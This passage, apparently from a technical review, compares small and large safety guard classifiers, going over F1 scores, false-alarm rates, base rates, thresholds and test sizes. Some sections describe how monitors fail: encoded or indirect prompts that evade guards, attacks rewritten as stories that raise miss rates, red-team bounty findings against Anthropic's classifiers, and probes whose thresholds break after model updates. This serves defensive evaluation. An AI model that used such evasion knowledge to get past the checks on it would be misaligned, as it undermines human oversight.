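Comparing different sizes of the same guard comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because the versions share a developer, a policy and usually their training data. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards, including two or three sizes from each of five families, on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts come from S-Eval, a test set that covers nine kinds of risk and includes prompts reworded to evade safeguards. The harmless ones come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

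The team also had four reasoning models answer the prompts. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and that reasoning can contain dangerous details even when the reply is a refusal. This produced 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and reply. Three large models labelled every part by majority vote, and human annotators decided the label when no model could support the majority label with an exact quotation.

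| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 48.4 | 52.9 | 51.0 |
| | 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 50.4 |
| | 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| | 4B | 88.3 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
| | 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 83.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| | 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
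| | 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that, within a model family, a larger base model consistently improves detection. The average gain from the smallest to the largest version is about 9 points on each kind of text, but the families differ widely. Llama Guard 3 gained 25 points on prompts, while Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard gained nothing. For Qwen3Guard, going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters added 3 points on prompts, and doubling the size to 8 billion added another 0.1.

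Model size predicts performance poorly across model families. The smallest Qwen3Guard beat the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 by 19 points when classifying both prompts and replies. It also came within 1.5 points of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts and matched it on replies.

On reasoning text, the 0.6-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard scored slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Training data probably explains part of the difference. Alibaba built both on its Qwen3 models, but trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million. Wu and colleagues caution that label quality and fine-tuning details may also have contributed.

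Some features of the test could distort these gaps. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, so a guard may partly tell them apart by style, which takes little ability. A low F1 can also result from a guard's threshold for flagging text. ShieldGemma flagged many harmless texts, whereas Llama Guard 4 and the larger Llama Guard 3 mostly erred by missing harmful ones. A different threshold might raise the scores of all three.

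### A small and a mid-sized guard against human labels

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared two guards with human judgment. The researchers wanted to know whether quantized chatbots comply with more harmful requests, so they first had to find out which automatic judge was reliable. Eight chatbots with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters answered requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. Two people labelled a sample of the replies without knowing which model had written each one or at what precision.

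Both the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, which ran at 16 bits, judged 86 of these replies. The published percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | WildGuard (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged | 15 of 27 | 22 of 27 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 15 of 59 | 6 of 59 |
| Recall | 55.6% | 81.5% |
| Precision | 50.0% | 78.6% |

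Llama Guard missed 44% of the harmful replies and had a false-alarm rate of 25%, while WildGuard missed 19% and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. WildGuard's 95% confidence intervals are 63.3 to 91.8% for recall and 60.5 to 89.8% for precision. Abbas and colleagues give intervals for Llama Guard on a slightly larger set of 90 replies, where its recall was 57.1% (39 to 73%) and its precision 48.5% (33 to 65%). The two models' intervals overlap a little, as expected with only 27 harmful replies.

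The sample also put Llama Guard at a disadvantage. Abbas and colleagues deliberately included many replies on which Llama Guard disagreed with a keyword search for refusals, and a guard is more likely to be wrong on such replies. They did not use WildGuard's verdicts to choose replies. They warn that the raw figures describe this sample and are not general error rates.

The human labels are uncertain too. Before the annotators resolved their disagreements, their Cohen's kappa was 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were choosing among four labels, which is harder than choosing between harmful and harmless.

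WildGuard and Llama Guard differ in developer and training data as well as size, but the TRACE results help separate these factors. On replies, WildGuard scored 69.9, 19 points more than the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which scored 51.0. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 66.0, 15 points more than the 1-billion-parameter version. A good part of the small Llama Guard's disadvantage on replies therefore seems to come from its size.

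### Small guards that keep up

#### One training method at three sizes

Better training can remove most of the advantage of size. *UniGuard* rewrote each of 1,000 publicly available safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a longer conversation, or the log of an AI agent using tools. It then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard to classify the cases correctly and to represent versions of the same case similarly inside the model.

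The three test sets use formats or policies that were missing from the training data. ATBench contains long logs of agents at work. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a classifier can tell if an agent broke a stated policy. DynaBench applies the same test to conversations, with policies that change from one example to the next.

| Model | Parameters | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
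| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyGuard | 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard | 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard | 4B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| UniGuard | 8B | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Increasing UniGuard from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its average F1 by half a point. Removing the part of the training that links versions of the same case lowered the small model's average by 20.5 points. Adding training examples based on PolicyGuardBench's policies raised the small model's score on that test by 5.5 points, while using the larger models raised it by 1 point.

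However, all three sizes were trained on the same 1,000 cases, and the larger ones might have gained more from additional data. The F1 scores may also overstate how well the guards perform. On a test set that is half harmful, a guard that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 67. UniGuard's 66 on ATBench is therefore hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

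#### A 300-million-parameter model and Mistral-7B

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple fine-tuned a small and a mid-sized model on the original training splits of ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. They tested both models on the matching test splits. The small model, Lite-Oute-1-300M, had a classification head.

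| Model | Parameters | ToxicChat F1 | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite-Oute-1-300M | 0.3B | 23.1 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 7B | 20.7 | 73.5 |

The small model scored higher on both, and the team chose it for the rest of the project. But an F1 of 21 or 23 on ToxicChat means neither model had learned the task. The training settings may also have lowered Mistral-7B's scores. Both models were trained with the same learning rate, which controls how far each batch of examples changes the weights, and large models often need a lower one. When the team later fine-tuned another version of Mistral-7B to write new training examples, they used a fifth of that rate.

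Ilin and colleagues' other experiments show how much training can change a model's score without changing its size. The 300-million-parameter model scored 49 on ToxicChat when trained with 3 passes through the data instead of 20, in a setup they describe as otherwise the same. It reached 59 after they removed training examples that the model kept getting wrong, which were probably mislabelled, and 69 after they combined cleaned data from three sources. Each of these changes moved the score by more than the 2-point gap between the two models in the first comparison.

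#### An encoder that reads the labels

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 0.3 billion parameters scores close to far larger guard models. The model is an encoder that takes the text and the possible labels as input, with a marker in front of each label. It turns each marker into a vector that reflects both the label and the text, and a small extra network converts each vector into a score. One pass therefore covers the overall verdict and 14 categories of harm.

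The guard flags a text if the overall verdict is "unsafe" or if any harm category applies. On a data-center graphics card at 16-bit precision, it took 26 milliseconds to judge a 64-token text, compared with 426 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

Zaratiana and colleagues compared it with six guards on five sets of prompts and four sets of replies. The last column leaves out one reply set, SafeRLHF, for a reason explained below the table.

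| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Replies | Replies without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 87.7 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 88.0 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| PolyGuard | 7B | 89.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| NemoGuard | 8B | 84.6 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 82.5 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 69.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

When classifying prompts, GLiGuard came within 2 points of the best guard. But two of the five prompt sets contain only harmful requests, and most of the guards scored close to 100 on them. On the three mixed sets, GLiGuard averaged 80.6, the same as WildGuard and 2.6 points less than NemoGuard, the best of the seven guards.

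GLiGuard's result on replies depends heavily on SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and the next best guard scored 70.5. Without that set, GLiGuard falls more than 6 points behind WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Its weakest result was on XSTest replies, where it scored 74.3 and WildGuard scored 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues note that words that only look dangerous sometimes trigger GLiGuard's harm categories on this set.

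They also chose the rule for combining the verdict with the harm categories by comparing averages on these same test sets. This added only 0.7 points on prompts and nothing on replies, so it has little effect on the comparison. GLiGuard still performs strongly for its size, particularly against Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, but its average on replies makes it look closer to the best mid-sized guards than it is.

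#### Students and their teacher

Cruz Filho and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether a small classifier can replace a larger one. They used a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained several much smaller models on those labels. They tested all the models on separate prompts whose labels did not come from Llama Guard.

The F1 scores below are averages over seven harm categories. A prediction counts as correct only if it names the right category, so the scores are lower than in the other studies. AILuminate is a public test set from the industry group MLCommons, and ALERT contains harmful prompts with adversarial wording. The false-alarm rates come from 600 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

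| Classifier | Parameters | AILuminate F1 | ALERT F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8B | 55.6 (52.4–58.6) | 58.8 (56.6–61.0) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 54.5 (51.2–57.5) | 59.8 (57.5–61.8) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5B | 50.3 (47.2–53.5) | 56.8 (54.5–59.0) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
| DistilBERT student | 0.07B | 50.0 (46.8–52.9) | 61.8 (59.4–64.1) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
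| Word-count model | – | 52.9 (49.9–55.3) | 53.3 (50.9–55.5) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |

The teacher scored about 5 points higher than the two students on AILuminate. On ALERT, the intervals of the teacher and both students overlap. Llama Guard's two sizes had almost equal F1 scores, but the smaller one raised more than twice as many false alarms, and the intervals for false alarms don't overlap. Meta's nine-language test showed the same pattern.

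The word-count model scored higher on AILuminate than either student, although it uses only the frequency of words and word fragments. Many harmful prompts evidently contain telltale words, so a classifier can score well on a test set without understanding sentences. The model's weakness appears only on the harmless prompts, a quarter of which it flagged.

The teacher missed 26% of 5,761 harmful prompts, the Qwen2.5 student missed 29% and DistilBERT missed 23%, counting a flag in any category as correct. The teacher and its students would be poor choices for anyone who needs a miss rate of a few percent.

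Cruz Filho and colleagues gave errors on rare categories more weight in training, because harmless prompts made up 68% of the data and categories such as self-harm were rare. Without this weighting, the AILuminate score of a network with 4 million parameters fell by 17 points, more than the 12-point gap between the weakest network in the study and the teacher, which is about 2,000 times larger.

### Why the results conflict

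The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. A fine-tuned small guard has learned a particular task from thousands of examples, whereas a general model usually gets only a written instruction. PolicyGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the kind of problem in PolicyGuardBench, beat GPT-5.2 by 6 points on that benchmark. On ATBench, however, it scored 7 and GPT-5.2 scored 67. Whether a small specialist outperforms a large general model can therefore depend on which benchmark a study uses.

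Comparisons also favor small guards when the test data resembles their training data. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's training data, and one of their five prompt tests comes from the same source. Ilin and colleagues likewise trained and tested on separate parts of the same collections. The test texts are new to the model but share the training data's style, topics and labelling policy. When the Apple team tested their guard on the OpenAI Moderation set, it scored about 60 to 66, compared with 81 for the best earlier result they cite. They suspect that their training data covered too few of the set's categories.

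The same problem may affect the false-alarm rates that Cruz Filho and colleagues report. Their 600 harmless test prompts came from collections that also supplied training prompts. No prompt was in both sets, but the students had trained on many similar ones. The Qwen2.5 student had a slightly lower false-alarm rate than its teacher (3.8% versus 4.8%), but the difference is within the margin of error and might disappear on harmless prompts from a new source.

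Scores from different papers are especially hard to combine. *UniGuard* reports an F1 of 78.8 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI Moderation set, while *GLiGuard* reports 68.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model is unlikely to be 10 points worse, so the papers probably differ in whether they count Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as harmful, or in how they calculate F1.

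Wrong labels in the test data can hide real differences. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, and a classifier's true accuracy is a. The test counts a verdict as correct if both the verdict and the label are right, or if both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

The measured gap in accuracy between two classifiers is therefore 1 − 2ε times the true gap. If 10% of the labels are wrong, true accuracies of 95% and 90% appear as 86% and 82%. If 20% are wrong, they appear as 77% and 74%, and the remaining gap of 3 points is easy to miss in a test with a few hundred items. The less accurate classifier makes twice as many errors as the other, but the wrong labels make it look only slightly worse.

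Label errors are sometimes systematic. If a guard was trained on labels from the same annotators or labelling model that produced the test labels, it may reproduce their errors and be scored as correct. This could favor a small specialist over a larger guard that identifies harm more accurately.

These effects suggest that a small guard's score on a familiar public test is close to the best it can do. The within-family results in TRACE are better evidence on the effect of size, and they still show a gap between small and larger guards, though training sometimes closes it. A developer with a few thousand labelled examples from their own service will probably gain more by fine-tuning a small guard on them than by using an 8-billion-parameter guard unchanged. Without such examples, the larger guard is the safer choice within most families.

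### Where small classifiers lose most

Classifiers of every size do poorly on requests that disguise their meaning. TRACE includes a group of prompts that use unusual encoding to hide a harmful request. On these prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 2 at 0.6 billion parameters, 25 at 4 billion and 44 at 8 billion, although the three versions scored within 3 points of each other on prompts overall.

Even a score of 44 is poor, because a model can apparently score 47 by flagging everything. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored exactly 47 on the same prompts and matched on every other measure for this group, which suggests that they did this. Larger models didn't score much higher in every family. PolyGuard scored 2 at its smaller size and 5 at its larger one, while YuFeng-XGuard scored 46 and 48.

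The gap between larger and smaller versions was wider on reasoning text than on prompts in some families and narrower in others. The larger PolyGuard led the smaller one by 8 points on prompts and 17 on reasoning. The larger version's lead grew from zero to 8 points for YuFeng-XGuard, but by only 1 point for Qwen3Guard. It shrank by more than half for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and even their larger versions did poorly on reasoning. There is therefore more reason to choose the larger PolyGuard or YuFeng-XGuard for monitoring a model's reasoning than for screening prompts alone.

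There is less evidence on implicit harm. Zaratiana and colleagues still want to fix GLiGuard's sensitivity to harmless trigger words and its difficulty with harmful intent in role-play. Both errors could come from relying on surface features of a text. Larger guards make them too. In one example from TRACE, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard passed crude sexual material because it took the comic, fictional framing as a sign that the text was harmless.

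Results also vary by type of harm. These are F1 scores from Cruz Filho and colleagues on AILuminate:

| Type of harm | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Llama Guard 3, 1B | Qwen2.5 student, 0.5B | DistilBERT student, 0.07B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 77.5 | 61.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Hate and defamation | 51.3 | 63.4 | 46.3 | 48.2 |
| Sexual content | 73.4 | 76.2 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| Self-harm | 68.4 | 61.6 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
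| Sensitive information | 38.9 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 36.6 |
| Harmful advice | 41.6 | 40.7 | 41.9 | 30.9 |
| Nonviolent crime | 38.4 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 32.3 |

The Qwen2.5 student trails its teacher by 14 points on self-harm and 10 on sexual content. On the last three categories, both do about equally badly. Models of very different sizes fail on the same categories, so Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect that the cause is vague category definitions, which a larger guard would not fix.

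Harmful advice covers medicine, law and finance, where the correct label may depend on whether a claim is true. The three language models score about the same in this category, but DistilBERT scores 11 points below the teacher. This is consistent with very small models lacking the necessary factual information, although the test has only 76 examples of harmful advice.

In TRACE, 17 of the 18 guards, including the smallest, scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones, so the Chinese prompts may have been easier. Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 shows the effect of size more clearly. At 16 bits, the larger guard led the smaller one by 4 F1 points in English and 7 in Vietnamese, but trailed it by 2 in Italian. A small guard's English score is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do in another language.

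Size and training can substitute for each other, most clearly when the policies are unfamiliar. On DynaBench, where the policy changes with each example, Qwen3Guard scored 57 at 0.6 billion parameters and 70 at 4 billion. After the UniGuard training, both sizes scored 75. On ATBench's agent logs, extra size didn't help without further training, since Qwen3Guard at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and Llama Guard 3 at 8 billion all scored below 10. A developer who wants to monitor an agent on a home computer should therefore look for a guard trained on agent logs before using more memory for a larger one.

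## What do the error rates mean when harmful content is rare?

Most published F1 scores come from test sets where a large share of the texts are harmful. Harmful messages are often rare in ordinary use, so a classifier with a high F1 score can still raise mostly false alarms. How useful it is depends on the base rate (the share of messages that are harmful), the threshold, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

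### A good classifier whose flags are mostly wrong

Take a classifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and give it 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, or 15%, are right. There are 99 times as many harmless messages as harmful ones, so 5% of the harmless ones far outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. With base rate π, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are right is:

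precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

The same classifier gives very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | Flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.03 |

F1 on a balanced test set doesn't predict performance in use, where harmful content is rare. The classifier in the table has the same two error rates in every row, but its F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.03 as harmful content becomes rarer. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call F1 a reliable indicator of how correctly a guard judges safety. Accuracy is also a poor measure, since this classifier is right on 95% of the 100,000 messages and a program that passed every message would be right on 99% without catching any harmful ones.

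When harm is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Only 17% of the classifier's flags would be correct if it caught every harmful message, compared with 48% if it instead cut its false-alarm rate to 1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the second case and advises developers to report precision over a range of plausible base rates.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of these detectors and found that attacks made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless session 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alerts were for real attacks. For a far larger monitor, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 4 bits, the figure was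 9.6%.

Small classifiers' flags are also less likely to be right when harmful content is rarer. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in a text to hijack the model that reads it. If one text in ten were an attack, 89% of the flags from a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small encoder, would be right. That share would fall to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000.

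### How much real traffic is harmful?

Published base rates range widely, mainly because studies count different things. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates about one in five real health conversations from four countries as high-risk, a category that includes replies that are only somewhat unsafe. The share was 8 to 12% for general health information and 40 to 48% for questions about a user's condition and care. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) cites research from the 2000s suggesting that one in ten conversations with a bot may contain abuse by the user.

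Flag rates are easier to find than base rates, but the two differ because flag rates include false alarms and leave out misses. In the field study *Safety Nudges* (2026), an auditing model flagged about two in five chatbot replies, partly because it also looked for common problems such as unreliable answers. By contrast, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of production traffic. A base rate of 1% is therefore a reasonable example, but developers can't assume it applies to their own traffic.

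Developers can correct a flag rate if they know the classifier's error rates. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes a standard method, which assumes that only the base rate differs between the test and real use. If q is the share of messages flagged:

π = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example, q is 5.85%, so the base rate is 0.85/85, or 1%. When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change this estimate a lot. A developer who believed the false-alarm rate was 5.5% instead of 5% would get a base rate of 0.4% from the same flags. Labelling a random sample avoids this problem but takes more work. If 10 of 1,000 sampled messages were harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate would be about 0.5% to 1.8%.

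How good a detector looks can depend on the base rate chosen. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misbehaving AI agents, reports that 60% of one detector's alerts are correct at a base rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic. If the base rate were 1%, only 15% of the alerts would be correct.

### Moving the threshold

To see how many extra misses a higher threshold causes, suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful texts follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that one threshold gives the error rates in the example. Other thresholds would then give these results for the 100,000 messages:

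| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 950 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 27% | 726 | 990 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 435 | 99 | 81% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row because it depends on the two curves, not the threshold. If a developer wants most flags to be right, this classifier will miss more than a quarter of the harmful messages.

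Real guards can do much worse at low false-alarm rates. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a guard based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 34% of bad behavior at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 39% at 1% and 44% at 2%.

### Comparing guards at the same false-alarm rate

Comparing two guards at the same false-alarm rate removes any difference that comes only from their default thresholds. A low rate such as 1% is close to what a service with mostly harmless traffic would need.

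*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports both F1 scores and detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate for guards of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On five public sets of prompts that include harmless ones, the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard has an average F1 of 81 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has 75, but WildGuard flags 18% of the harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3 only 6%. When both are set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 catches more of the harmful ones, 48% compared with 45% for WildGuard.

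The reversal comes from one test set, Aegis 2.0, on which WildGuard caught 5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 44%. On the other four, WildGuard caught more, 55% against 49%. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but both guards missed about half of the harmful prompts, which is not apparent from their F1 scores. Choi and colleagues also trained their own guard at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but they report only F1 for those sizes (78 and 79 on public prompts, against 86 at 7 billion), so it is unclear how the small versions would do at 1%.

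Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used one threshold per guard throughout, set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat. He then tested 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings with the same intent. These are the shares that each guard flagged:

| Guard | Parameters | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
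| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The largest guard did best on indirect requests and worst on blunt ones, so even a comparison at a fixed rate depends on which harmful texts the test contains. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests but missed 46% of them.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

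A threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate only on texts like those used to set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that spot jailbreaks from the internal activations of chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On real user messages in ToxicChat, one detector flagged 12 to 27% of harmless messages, depending on the chat model.

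Resetting the threshold on real messages brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but with Llama 2 as the chat model, the average share of attacks caught fell from 97% to 57%. Much of the apparent performance had depended on the extra flags. A small error in setting the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. For one kind of attack, the share caught rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

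The false positive rate also depends on the type of harmless text. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a threshold chosen using harmless prompts with alarming words flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

Changing the model can also change the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a larger model's activations. They updated the larger model while keeping the probe and its threshold fixed. In the worst of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold restored the rate. Quantization also changes a guard's scores, so it makes sense to reset the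 threshold after quantizing.

Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate requires many harmless texts. In a sample of 200, a 1% rate depends on the two highest-scoring texts, compared with the top 100 in a sample of 10,000.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

To choose between thresholds or classifiers, a developer has to decide how bad a miss is. Let the cost ratio k be the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. A share 1 − π of messages is harmless, and each has a chance f of causing a false alarm, at a cost of 1. A share π is harmful, and each has a chance m of causing a miss, at a cost of k. The expected cost per message is therefore:

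cost = (1 − π) × f + π × k × m

Consider two invented classifiers. Classifier A misses 5% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones. Classifier B misses 20% and flags 1%. Real guards can differ this much: for four mid-sized ones, *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports miss rates from 11% to 50% and false-alarm rates from 4% to 19%. The table shows the cost per 1,000 messages, measured in false alarms:

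| Base rate | Cost ratio | A | B | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 105 | 30 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 104 | 30 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 149 | 210 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 140 | 209 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 590 | 2,009 | 10,000 |

On a balanced test, A has a higher F1 than B, 0.93 against 0.88. But when 1% of content is harmful and a miss counts as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, A's total weighted error is more than three times B's and slightly higher than with no classifier. At that base rate, A becomes the better choice only if a miss is at least 60 times as bad as a false alarm. When 10% of content is harmful, a ratio of 6 is enough.

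The formula also gives the best threshold for a single classifier. If missing a harmful text is k times as bad as flagging a harmless one, a text with probability p of being harmful has an expected loss of k × p if it is passed and 1 − p if it is flagged. Flagging has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + k), which is 0.09 for k = 10 and 0.01 for k = 100. This rule works only if the classifier's scores match the actual rate of harm.

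In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of cyberattack requests. They gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because real attacks are very rare. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, this weighting would treat a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. They had first given the miss rate a fifth of its final weight. With that setting, the type of probe they selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. They judged the misses too frequent and changed the weights, after which it flagged 0.7% of the ordinary prompts and missed 9% of the attacks.

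### How many test items does a safety claim need?

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence for a safety-critical decision. If a classifier's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n independent harmful items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n. With no misses in 300 harmful items, the bound is about 1%. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful items with no misses.

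*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports 6 misses in 369 harmful items (1.6%) and 1 false alarm in 238 harmless ones (0.4%). The 95% intervals are 0.6 to 3.5% for misses and 0.01 to 2.3% for false alarms. If 1% of items are harmful, the uncertainty in the false alarm rate alone means that 30% to 99% of the guard's flags could be correct.

The test items must also be independent. If a test contains 300 prompts but only 30 distinct requests, each worded ten ways, and the classifier treats all wordings of a request alike, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published set of attacks shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the text added to it, so they added a second set with 850 distinct requests and reported its results separately.

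Comparing two good classifiers takes even more texts. A developer who tests each classifier on different texts needs about 8,200 harmful texts per classifier to tell a 5% miss rate from a 6% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both on the same texts usually takes fewer, because texts that both catch or both miss don't help show which is better. If the classifiers disagree on 3% of the texts, about 2,400 are enough. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 10%, and using the same texts no longer reduces the number needed per classifier.

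Finding these texts in real traffic is slow. At a base rate of 1%, a developer would have to label about 240,000 random messages to collect 2,400 harmful ones. Checking only flagged messages would be quicker but would never find the harmful ones the classifier missed. In the opening example, the 100 misses are spread among 94,150 passed messages, so a reviewer would find about one for every 940 passed messages checked.

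These calculations assume that future inputs resemble a random test sample, so they don't hold against an attacker, who looks for inputs the classifier misses and can reuse any that work. At a 1% miss rate, even an attacker who tries random rewordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one through in 300 attempts. Deliberate rewording can work better than random rewording. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of short attacks in their original wording, but 42% after a language model rewrote them as stories.

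When attackers are determined, the effort needed to break a system is a more useful measure than a miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack Anthropic's classifiers and counted the serious vulnerabilities they found. There were 13 in 695,000 queries to an older system and 2 in 226,000 to a newer one, and the paper concluded that the newer system was more robust. This is weak evidence, because at the older system's rate testers would expect to find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and would find two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. Attacks that worked on every test question took an average of 27 hours to find on the older system, while the only one found on the newer system took 100 hours. This also suggests that the newer system is more robust, but a single attack is weak evidence too.

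## Can the confidence score of a small classifier be trusted or corrected?

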